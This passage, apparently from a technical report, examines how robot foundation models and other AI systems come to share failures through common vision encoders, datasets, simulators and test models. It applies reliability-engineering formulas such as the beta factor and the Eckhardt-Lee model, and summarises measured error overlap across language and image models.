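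Physical Intelligence separates the two parts differently. Ai and colleagues block corrections from π0.7's action expert before they reach the backbone. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting a coarser, tokenised version of the same actions, which makes its training more stable. Robot data can therefore still improve the backbone's image processing, but an error that appears only in the action expert's fine movements will not correct it.

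Makers who fine-tune the same vision encoder on similar recordings may change it in similar ways, so fine-tuning doesn't ensure that two brands of robot will interpret a scene differently. Whether they do depends on how much the makers' recordings have in common.

### Robot recordings that several developers use

Recording robots is slow and expensive because a person usually has to steer the machine through each task, so developers pool their recordings. The largest such collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Fang and colleagues found that its parts vary widely in quality, in how they represent movements and in how accurately their written instructions describe what the robot does.

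DROID has about 76,000 recordings of a single type of arm, the Franka, in many different buildings. Fang and colleagues list its weaknesses as idle stretches, failed attempts and repetitive instructions. BridgeData V2 has about 60,000 recordings of a small, cheap arm, many of them in toy kitchens. LeRobot's community recordings, made by hobbyists and researchers with low-cost arms, show a wide range of rooms, but some have "lerobot_test" where the instruction should be.

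A developer who lists several of these datasets may have less variety than the list suggests, because some of them overlap. BridgeData V2, for example, is also part of Open X-Embodiment. Fang and colleagues concluded that all the public collections together were not enough to train a model for real workplaces. They found too little variation in objects and layouts, and no good recordings of the two-armed robot they wanted to use, so they recorded 720 hours of their own data.

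Developers can also make different datasets from the same download. The MolmoAct2 team discarded poor DROID recordings and rewrote the instructions for the rest. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) lists a downloadable policy with DROID in its name, but the two teams may not have kept the same recordings. The shared name is still a useful warning, since policies fine-tuned on DROID tend to fail in the same scenes.

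### A robot that never receives the instruction

Recordings can also have a subtler gap, with plenty of scenes but only one task in each. If every recording that shows a cabinet has the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn to open any cabinet it sees without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could perform without the instructions by training a VLA built on Qwen3-VL with camera images alone and comparing it with one that also received the instructions.

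LIBERO is a collection of simulated household tasks with example recordings, which many developers use both to fine-tune models and to compare them. In three of its four suites, each scene goes with one task. In the fourth, Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer are used for several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove.

| LIBERO suite | Success with images and instruction | Success with images only |
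|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Goal has ten tasks, so 9.8 per cent is about what a robot would achieve by picking one at random. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulation benchmark, the image-only model succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time and the full model 47.8 per cent.

Lian and colleagues express the problem as a limit on what training can teach:

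I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The left side measures how much information the action and the instruction provide about each other once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is when only the scene is known. That uncertainty is about 3.3 bits if a scene has ten equally likely tasks, but zero if it has only one, in which case the instruction doesn't help the model predict the recorded actions.

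The full model scored 97.4 per cent on Goal, so it does use the instruction when its training data require it. The experiment shows that three of the four LIBERO suites couldn't detect a VLA that ignored its instructions, but it doesn't prove that ordinary VLAs ignore theirs. When many providers report scores on the same suites, their models can all pass with the same flaw.

Such a shortcut also makes the wrong movement predictable. Suppose two makers fine-tune on recordings in which mugs always go on the shelf, and a customer asks for a mug to be put in the sink. Both makers' robots might then put it on the shelf. The DeepMind team saw a similar error in a Gemini policy. When it was supposed to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

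Besides better recordings, a different training objective can also help. Lian and colleagues rewarded actions that reveal which instruction the robot received. With the same recordings, average success on SimplerEnv, a simulated test, rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. Two makers with identical data can therefore end up with different weaknesses if only one trains against the shortcut.

### Simulators and synthetic data

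Simulators and generated images could spread errors more widely than encoders do, because makers with entirely different models use them. Figure, for example, trains its own model but uses NVIDIA's simulation tools. A simulator advances a virtual world in tiny time steps. At each step it detects which surfaces are touching, computes the forces between them and moves everything accordingly. Contact is the hardest part to simulate, because real surfaces bend, stick and get wet, and a simulator usually reduces all of this to a few numbers, such as a coefficient of friction.

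A single wrong number can teach a robot the wrong grip. To hold a mug between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = m · g / (2μ)

where m is the mug's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a mug of 350 grams and a simulated μ of 0.8, 2.1 newtons are enough. If the real mug is wet and its μ is only 0.4, the fingers need 4.3 newtons. A policy that has learned to press with 3 newtons never drops the mug in the simulator and always drops it in the kitchen. Every maker who trained with that friction value could have the same problem, whichever model it uses.

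Developers know that simulated friction and weight can be wrong, so they commonly vary both at random during training. This works if the real value lies within the range they chose, and makers who copy the same example settings also copy the range. Makers will probably catch a wrong friction value once they try the task on a real robot, because dropped mugs are easy to notice. Errors in situations that they only simulate are more likely to last.

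Developers can look for some of these errors with NVIDIA's robot-training software, Isaac Lab 3.0, which Docca reports can switch between two physics programs, PhysX and Newton. If a grasp works in one program and fails in the other, at least one of them models the contact incorrectly. A grasp that works in both may still fail in reality, because the two programs can use the same wrong friction value.

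Other synthetic data come from models that generate images or video. According to *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026), GR00T relies on the Isaac Sim simulator for large amounts of training data, while Cosmos adds variations of scenes and rare events. Real recordings contain few rare events, which makes generated ones useful for training but also leaves developers little to check them against. If a video model regularly shows a glass bouncing when a real one would shatter, all the policies trained on its videos could learn to handle glass too roughly.

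A robot maker may use NVIDIA's synthetic data without any announced tie to the company. *Cosmos 3* lists five synthetic datasets that anyone can download, including ones covering robot scenes, physical interactions and warehouse work. Docca also describes an open NVIDIA workflow that turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations. If the workflow regularly places the thumb a centimetre too low, everyone who uses it will get demonstrations with the same error. GR00T 2 also learned from real human activity, including 100,000 hours of first-person video, so a developer can't assume that all of NVIDIA's training data is synthetic.

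Generated images can also affect a robot while it works. π0.7 can receive a picture of what the scene should look like a few moments later, such as a hand already on the fridge handle. The picture comes from a separate model that Physical Intelligence developed from BAGEL, an open image generator. If that model generates a picture with the hand in the wrong place, the robot may aim for that place. Ai and colleagues randomly left these pictures out during training so that π0.7 can also work without them.

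### Testing a robot model in the same company's video model

Providers have begun to use video models for testing as well. Choromanski and colleagues fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings. Given a picture of the scene and a series of planned robot positions, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show. The policy uses these images to plan its next movements, and the model then generates new images. A person watches the resulting eight-second video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

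The team compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. In ordinary scenes, Veo ranked the versions accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team then tested four changes to the scenes, which were a different background, a small toy as a distraction, a large toy as a distraction, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best version, Veo correctly predicted that distractions would hurt performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most.

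The correlation between predicted and real success across these four changes was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. But two unrelated sets of four numbers would correlate that strongly, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. The team also calculated a rank-violation score, which takes the largest real difference in success that Veo put in the wrong order for each change and averages these differences. The score was 0.06, or six percentage points, so the ranking mistakes were small. The comparison across all eight versions in ordinary scenes is a useful second check, though those scenes resembled the training data for both Veo and the policies.

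Both measures compare success rates, so a video model could do well on them and still be wrong about which scenes cause the failures.

A fault the policy and the video model share would be particularly hard to detect this way. Google's Gemini models wrote captions for Veo's training data. A Gemini image model edited the test scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the scenes for the safety tests. Suppose these models and the robot policy all fail to detect clear glass. The captions would then seldom mention it, Veo might draw it poorly or let a gripper pass through it, and Gemini might not select a scene with a broken glass as hazardous. The robot would pass because the test hardly included the hazard. DeepMind hasn't named the policy's backbone, so it is unclear how much the policy has in common with these models.

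Veo's known weaknesses make this plausible. The team reports that Veo has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and in one generated video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Veo predicts too many failures on average, which offers some protection, but it could still predict too few in one kind of scene, and the average would hide that.

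The safety tests found real dangers. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, a robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These checks confirm that Veo's predictions of danger can be right, but they can't measure how many dangers it missed, because the team chose scenes where Veo had already shown a problem. To find the others, a provider would have to take scenes where its video model shows no danger and try them on a real robot, or in a simulator that another company built from different data.

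## How reliability engineers calculate failures with a shared cause

Nuclear plants and chemical works often have two or more components for the same safety task in case one fails. Extra components give little protection against a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables them all. Engineers have two main ways to calculate how likely this is. One, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failures into shared and separate ones. The other, a theory that two NASA researchers developed for software in 1985, explains why programs can fail together even when they have no parts in common. For robots, the two approaches can lead to very different conclusions about how much of an overlap in failures is due to a shared foundation model.

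### The beta factor

Suppose a tank has two pressure sensors, each of which fails to raise an alarm with probability p. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a sensor's failures that come from a cause that disables both. Engineers treat the rest as independent, so the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance that both sensors fail from a shared cause, and the second is the chance that they fail for separate reasons. If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, meaning one failure in ten has a shared cause, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than a hundredth of that. The total is about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times the 0.000001 it would be if all failures were independent.

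A third sensor of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. More reliable sensors would help, but less than if failures were independent. If each failed half as often and β stayed the same, the chance of joint failure would fall by half instead of three quarters.

The effect is much smaller for components that fail often. In the earlier hundred-scene test, each robot failed in 10 scenes. With a beta factor of 0.1, the two would fail together in about 1.8 scenes on average, compared with 1 if their failures were independent. That difference is too small to detect reliably in a single test of that size. If the beta factor stays constant while robots become more reliable, shared causes will account for a growing proportion of their joint failures.

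The basic model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which matters when there are more than two components. Suppose four robot brands each fail in three scenes, and every pair of brands has exactly one of those scenes in common. All four brands might fail in one scene, with each brand's other two failures in scenes where no other brand fails. Or there might be six scenes, with a different pair of brands failing in each. Tests that compare two brands at a time would give the same results in both cases, even though all four brands fail in the same scene only in the first case.

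*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) compares several failure models that are identical for every pair of components but differ in how many components fail at once. Engineers can capture this difference with the alpha-factor model, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes. This model replaces β with separate numbers for the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

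### Where the value of β comes from

The most direct way to estimate β is to count, from incident records, how many of a component's failures also occurred in its counterparts, but such records are sparse. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together.

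They therefore also use scoring tables, such as the one in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. An engineer grades a design on features such as how far apart its components are and how much they differ, and the total gives a value for β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.1 for well-designed redundant equipment. For programmable electronics of different designs, the standard expects about 0.005 to 0.05, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*

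Identical software can score far higher. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied a scoring table to a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The system has eight identical processors, two in each of four separate divisions, all running the same software. The team scored faults that would disable both processors in a division separately from faults that would disable all eight.

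| Processors that fail together | β for hardware | β for software |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |
| All eight | 0.045 | 0.429 |

A processor can fail in either way, so engineers add its scores together. For software the total is 0.997, so only 0.3 per cent of a processor's software failures affect it alone.

These scores are engineering judgements, and Bao and colleagues had to change the table to get them. The original table came from work on physical equipment and can't produce a value above 0.3. They expected identical software to share most of its failures, so they widened the range to 0.001 to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity. The lack of diversity contributes 0.24 of the 0.429. With the best grade for diversity and the same grades for everything else, the processors' score would have been 0.19.

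A high beta factor doesn't by itself mean a high risk. Bao and colleagues calculated that shared software faults hardly affected the shutdown system's reliability, because the software rarely fails and the system has many redundant parts. More than 95 per cent of the calculated failure probability came from a mechanical fault that stops the control rods from dropping.

A scoring table for robots would have to cover whether two products share a vision encoder, a backbone, recordings or a simulator. There is little evidence on how many points to give each answer.

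### Why separately built programs fail together

One way to avoid shared software faults is to have separate teams write programs for the same task. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why these programs are unlikely to fail independently. Designers had hoped they would, as worn-out hardware often does.

They considered everyone who might write a program to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of these people whose program would fail on it. For robots, x can be a scene and θ(x) the chance that a separately developed model fails there. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

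P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be the square of the mean difficulty. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If each condition applies half the time, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails together in 26 per cent of tosses instead of 25, although neither coin affects the other.

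The gap is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose separately developed robots fail half the time in 1 per cent of scenes, perhaps those with clear glass, and 0.1 per cent of the time in the rest. Each robot then fails in about 0.6 per cent of all scenes. If failures were independent, two robots would both fail in 0.0036 per cent of scenes, but the actual figure is 0.25 per cent, about 70 times as high. Almost all the joint failures occur in the glass scenes.

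Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how hard inputs affect a system that takes a majority vote among several programs. In their example, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1 and 10 per cent of programs to fail. A designer who assumed that programs fail independently would use 5 programs to get the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion, but would need 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

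Voting can even increase the chance of error on inputs where most programs fail. If each program has a 60 per cent chance of failing on an input, the majority of three will be wrong 65 per cent of the time.

The two researchers had no measurements of θ, so their distributions are illustrative. Their general prediction has held up well in experiments on conventional software, including one by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues conclude from this work that using two different programs typically makes failure ten to a hundred times less likely. This is a large gain, but much smaller than if the programs failed independently. One explanation they offer is that separate developers make similar mistakes because parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

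### When different methods have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool of developers, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different methods of development. Method A then has its own failure chances, θA, and method B has θB:

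P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have difficulty with the same inputs. If each does well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, one robot might use colour cameras and fail half the time in the 1 per cent of scenes that are dark. Another might use a sensor that projects infrared light and fail half the time in a different 1 per cent that are in strong sun. If both fail 0.1 per cent of the time in all other scenes, each fails in about 0.6 per cent of scenes overall. But they fail together in only 0.0011 per cent, less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

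The same reasoning applies to physical components. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends a hardware model in which a component's chance of failure depends on its surroundings. Two brands of rubber gripper with no shared supplier might both slip in a damp kitchen, whereas a suction cup might work better in damp conditions but worse in dusty ones.

Two systems could in theory fail together less often than independent systems would, but developers can't count on it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that using different types of sensor can often reduce common influences on performance but not eliminate them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) found it hard to get the error correlation between simple image-processing networks below 0.5, even with separate training data and architectures.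 Those networks all used the same kind of sensor. Most current VLAs likewise work from ordinary camera images, and many use a version of SigLIP, so scenes that are hard for one are probably often hard for others.

### Telling hard scenes from shared parts

Robot models that share parts don't fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that developers work in isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013) consider such isolation unlikely even for conventional software, and extended the earlier models to cover development processes that influence each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that shared foundation models are strictly worse than the case Eckhardt and Lee studied, because the overlap is built in.

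Sharing can be added to the formula as a third term:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ + extra overlap from shared parts

The extra overlap is the probability that both robots fail in a scene, minus θ(x)², averaged over all scenes. It is zero for separately developed models and largest when both robots run exactly the same model and always fail in the same scenes. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which each robot fails in about 6,000 of a million scenes.

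| The two robots | Joint failures per million scenes |
|---|---|
| Failures independent | 36 |
| Separately developed models, same hard scenes | 2,500 |
| Same model | 6,000 |

Two robots with the same model fail together 167 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but only 2.4 times as often as two robots with unrelated models. Hard scenes alone make joint failure about 70 times as likely as independence would predict, and a customer who bought a second brand with an unrelated model would still face that increase.

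An engineer who fitted the beta-factor formula to only the failures of the two unrelated robots would get a β of 0.42. That is close to the nuclear team's score for identical software in all eight processors, even though these robots have nothing in common. A high beta factor, like the overlap in the hundred-scene test, therefore doesn't prove that a shared model is at fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly note that the correlation their own beta factor attributes to shared components is only the most that removing those components could eliminate.

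### Robots are not each other's backups

Engineers developed these models for plants that lose their protection only when several redundant components fail. Robots of different brands usually don't serve as backups for one another. If a robot drops a mug in a hotel, the damage is the same whether or not another brand's robot drops one elsewhere.

If two robots each fail once in a thousand scenes, they will average two failures in total for every thousand scenes each robot sees, whatever the beta factor (β). A shared cause changes how those failures cluster, which affects how far a fleet's total harm can rise above its average. The beta factor can describe the clustering, but estimating total harm also requires the number of robots and the harm each failure causes.

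The formulas apply directly when one robot backs up another. Suppose a hospital sends a second brand of robot to finish whatever the first can't do. If each robot fails in one scene in a thousand and β is 0.1, the second will fail in about 10 per cent of the scenes where the first failed, rather than 0.1 per cent. Both will therefore fail in about one scene in 10,000. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one robot alone, but about a hundred times the rate the hospital would expect if the failures were independent.

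A fleet of robots is more like a weapons stockpile than a nuclear plant, since a stockpile also consists of many similar units that may contain the same faulty part. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, discuss using different components to limit how much of the stockpile one faulty component can affect. The slides cover both the beta factor and the models of Littlewood and Miller, and describe the beta factor as "tricky" to determine without enough data.

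Another difficulty is that robot models change. A beta factor based on years of records for one type of valve is useful because the valve stays much the same. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that sorts network traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 of about 170,000 test sessions that it had previously got right. They warn that retraining could create new joint failures in a vehicle, for instance if a camera network stops recognising obstacles that the laser sensor also misses. A robot maker could likewise improve its model's average performance and still make its robots fail in more of the same situations as another brand's.

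### Attempts to estimate β for learned models

There seems to be no public incident record from which to estimate a beta factor for robot foundation models. Such a record would have to list the scene and model version for each failure, but robot makers seldom disclose even which model they use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander have derived a value for language models. They started from an earlier result on nine models, from seven model families, that served as judges of other models' answers. Because the judges' errors overlapped, the panel was worth only about two independent judges. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is

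effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an effective number of two, ρ is about 0.44. Assuming that each judge misses 10 per cent of faults, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a β of about 0.46. Any two judges would then both miss about 5 faults in 100, the same overlap as in the earlier example of two robots that fail together in 5 of 100 scenes.

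They call the figure "indicative, not established" because the judges graded text and did not audit anything. Like any beta factor calculated only from joint failures, the figure also doesn't separate flaws the judges share from answers that were hard to judge.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, measuring how strongly the failures of language-model agents were associated. The association was 0.92 for agents that ran the same model. Switching one agent to a different model lowered it in all six comparisons, so the shared model contributed to the overlap. Replacements from the same company and from a different company showed no consistent difference, but the study tried only one of each.

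In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a beta factor for three language models that read chemical hazard information and vote on the answer. The factor is the fraction of the best model's failures that are shared with the others. They didn't estimate it but tried values from 0 to 1. Across that range, the upper estimate of the system's failure probability rose only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent, because the best model rarely failed and so had few failures to share. The main danger was that the two weaker models would outvote it.

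Their experiment also shows how repeated runs on a few substances can mislead. The team ran each model ten times on each of nine substances. On the seven substances with several hazard statements, the two weaker models would have failed together in about three runs if their failures were independent, but they never did. This is weak evidence that the models' weaknesses complement each other, because one model's failures all came from a single substance and the other's from three. Even unrelated models would have had a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap. Likewise, testing two robots ten times on the same glass mug would give little more evidence about shared blind spots than testing them once, so the robots need to be tested on many different scenes.

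Measuring how often two reliable robots fail together takes a very large number of scenes. If each robot fails once in a thousand scenes and β is 0.1, they will fail together about once in 10,000, so observing ten joint failures would take around 100,000 different scenes. Today's robots fail far more often, so smaller tests can detect overlap, but the result may not apply to the rarer failures that remain after developers fix the common ones. Simulation is the only practical way to run 100,000 scenes, and a flaw in the simulator could make both robots fail in scenes that either would handle in reality.

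## Measured overlap of errors in language and image models

Language and image models are much easier to test at large scale than robots, because researchers can give the same thousands of questions or pictures to hundreds of models. Several teams have measured how much these models' errors overlap, and some have compared models that share parts with models that don't.

### Shared training data and shared foundation models

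Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: if organisations build their systems from the same data or models, more people will get a wrong result from every system. They measured this with a ratio:

overlap ratio = share of people for whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. In the hundred-scene test, one joint failure is expected by chance, so five would give a ratio of 5.

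The team first tested shared data, using German credit records and US census records. They trained several models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone has a job and whether they have health insurance. In some tests all the models learned from the same records, and in others each model learned from different records drawn from the same pool. Sharing records usually raised the ratio but hardly changed the error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The difference faded as the training sets grew, because two large samples from one pool are much alike. Likewise, a robot maker's own recordings may do little to make its errors differ from a rival's if both record in similar kitchens.

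Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to detect earrings or necklaces in photos of celebrities. Some models started from random weights, some used a simple classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder (a method called probing), and the rest were fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Errors overlapped most among the models trained from scratch, less with probing and least with fine-tuning. The researchers had expected training from scratch to give the least overlap. They suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the celebrity photos, and that CLIP's much broader pretraining kept the other models from doing the same.

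A similar test with the language model RoBERTa included no models trained from scratch. Probing produced the most overlap. Full fine-tuning and BitFit, a lighter method that leaves 99.92 per cent of the original weights unchanged, produced about as much overlap as each other. The number of weights that two products share may therefore be a poor guide to how many errors they share. The language result is weaker evidence, because each task used different texts and the team could compare failure rates only for groups of texts.

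These results suggest that two robot makers who freeze the same backbone will share more failures than two who retrain it. They also suggest that avoiding a shared model doesn't guarantee less overlap, since a maker that trains from scratch on the same public recordings as its rivals could share more errors with them. But the image models had different tasks, whereas robots of two brands often do the same job.

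*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows mathematically why a shared backbone can still matter after fine-tuning. Let q be the chance that a fine-tuned model fails on a given input, which depends on the backbone it started from. If two makers fine-tune the same backbone independently, then

P(both fail) = mean of q² ≥ (mean of q)²

where the right-hand side is the chance of joint failure with separately trained backbones. Suppose that half of all possible backbones lead to failure on a glass mug 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent. Two robots with separate backbones both fail 25 per cent of the time, and two with the same backbone 41 per cent. Repeating the fine-tuning generally won't remove a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

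*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) studied a task closer to a robot's, outlining structures in medical images. Models built on the same frozen encoder tended to make errors in the same places. Their errors overlapped more than those of models with different encoders, but the gap was smaller when the part added to the encoder was more elaborate. That is encouraging for robot makers with large action experts, but the gap could also have shrunk because the models with different encoders had become more alike.

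### Commercial systems that fail on the same items

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used records of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. There were three systems for each of three tasks: recognising facial emotions, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text is positive. On all eleven test sets, the three systems failed together more often than independent systems would. The table shows four of the sets. Its third column gives the joint failure rate expected of independent systems, which is the product of the three error rates.

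| Task and test set | Best system wrong | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions, RAFDB | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken digits, DIGIT | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Positive or negative text, WAIMAI | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

The ratio rises steeply as the systems become more accurate, because accurate systems would almost never all fail on the same item by chance. But in every row, the other two systems also fail on slightly more than half of the items that the best system gets wrong. This proportion is more useful than the ratio to a customer who wants to know whether a second or third brand would help when the first fails. It ranges from 13 to 67 per cent across all eleven sets.

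These figures don't show that shared parts caused the overlap. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team knew nothing about the training data or models behind the products. Some items were also inherently hard. The systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, though they also failed together on some faces the labellers agreed about. Difficulty could explain all the overlap only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. In a separate test on photos of skin lesions, the errors of two dermatologists overlapped even more than those of two models.

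Improving one system did little to reduce the number of items that all three got wrong. On average, only 10 per cent of a system's gains were on items that both others had failed, although such items made up 27 per cent of its earlier mistakes. Amazon's system, for example, corrected 78 of these shared failures on the WAIMAI dataset in a year but created 78 new ones.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

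*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so agreement on right answers doesn't count. It uses multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face and one from Stanford called HELM. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed.

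| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if models pick wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | — |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models agree more when they share a company or architecture, but this explains only a small part of their agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, two average models from different companies and with different architectures would still agree about 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy also affects agreement, and on HELM its effect is far larger than that of a shared company.

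When both models in a pair were wrong, some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer. A Llama model that can process images matched a related text-only Llama model in 97 per cent of these cases. This is relevant to robot makers because VLAs also start from models that developers extended from text to images. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, though neither company has publicly described a connection. Customers therefore can't assume that products from different companies are unrelated.

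However, even unrelated models can agree more often than the random-choice rate if one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong answers fall on one of three wrong options, with 10 per cent on each of the others. Two unrelated models would then agree 66 per cent of the time when both are wrong, more than the HELM average.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a measure that considers both whether two models err on the same questions and whether they give the same wrong answers. Like the κ of Geirhos and colleagues, CAPA corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability that a model gives to each option. The measures can give quite different numbers for the same results. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, with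 four options each, and each model gets 100 wrong. They are both wrong on 50 questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 30 of those.

| Measure | Result | Result expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio | 5 | 1 |
| κ | 0.44 | 0 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| CAPA | 0.36 | 0 |

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike, which agrees with the regression above. If robot models show the same trend, robots from two brands will fail together less often as the models improve, but when one fails, the other will be less likely than before to succeed.

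### Hard questions and shared weaknesses

Most of these baselines treat all questions as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for difficulty:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. With this baseline, most of the excess overlap disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. That fits Eckhardt and Lee's argument that hard inputs alone can make separately developed programs fail together.

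But the baseline has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If all OpenAI models miss a question because of the same gap in training, the question looks hard until a model from another company answers it correctly. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess overlap among them seemed to vanish, and it returned as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues couldn't determine whether the HELM models really share few weaknesses or are too similar for the method to detect the weaknesses they share.

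Robot tests have the same problem. If every robot in a test has a SigLIP encoder that misses clear glass, the glass scenes will look difficult for robots in general. The test needs some robots with unrelated encoders that might succeed on those scenes.

### Predicting joint failures from how models write

A customer who can't inspect two models may still be able to estimate how similar they are from their outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this with a file-compression program. If two texts contain similar patterns, the program needs less space to store them together. The distance between texts x and y is

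distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

where C is the compressed size and xy is one text followed by the other. Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,600 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Tieman and Markou also shuffled each text and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions could predict, which left differences in the order of characters rather than in how often each appears.

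The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, this would be 30 out of 150, or 20 per cent. They corrected for chance using the wrong answers of the other 36 models, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

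Pairs of models whose writing differed more failed together less often on all ten sets. After the team accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Corrected joint failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. The link is real but weak, and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in rank. It also doesn't show which shared part, if any, is responsible. Tieman and Markou suggest extending the method to records of what AI agents observe and do. Robot logs contain such records, but the result may not hold for them.

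### Forecasts and a correlation that is easy to misread

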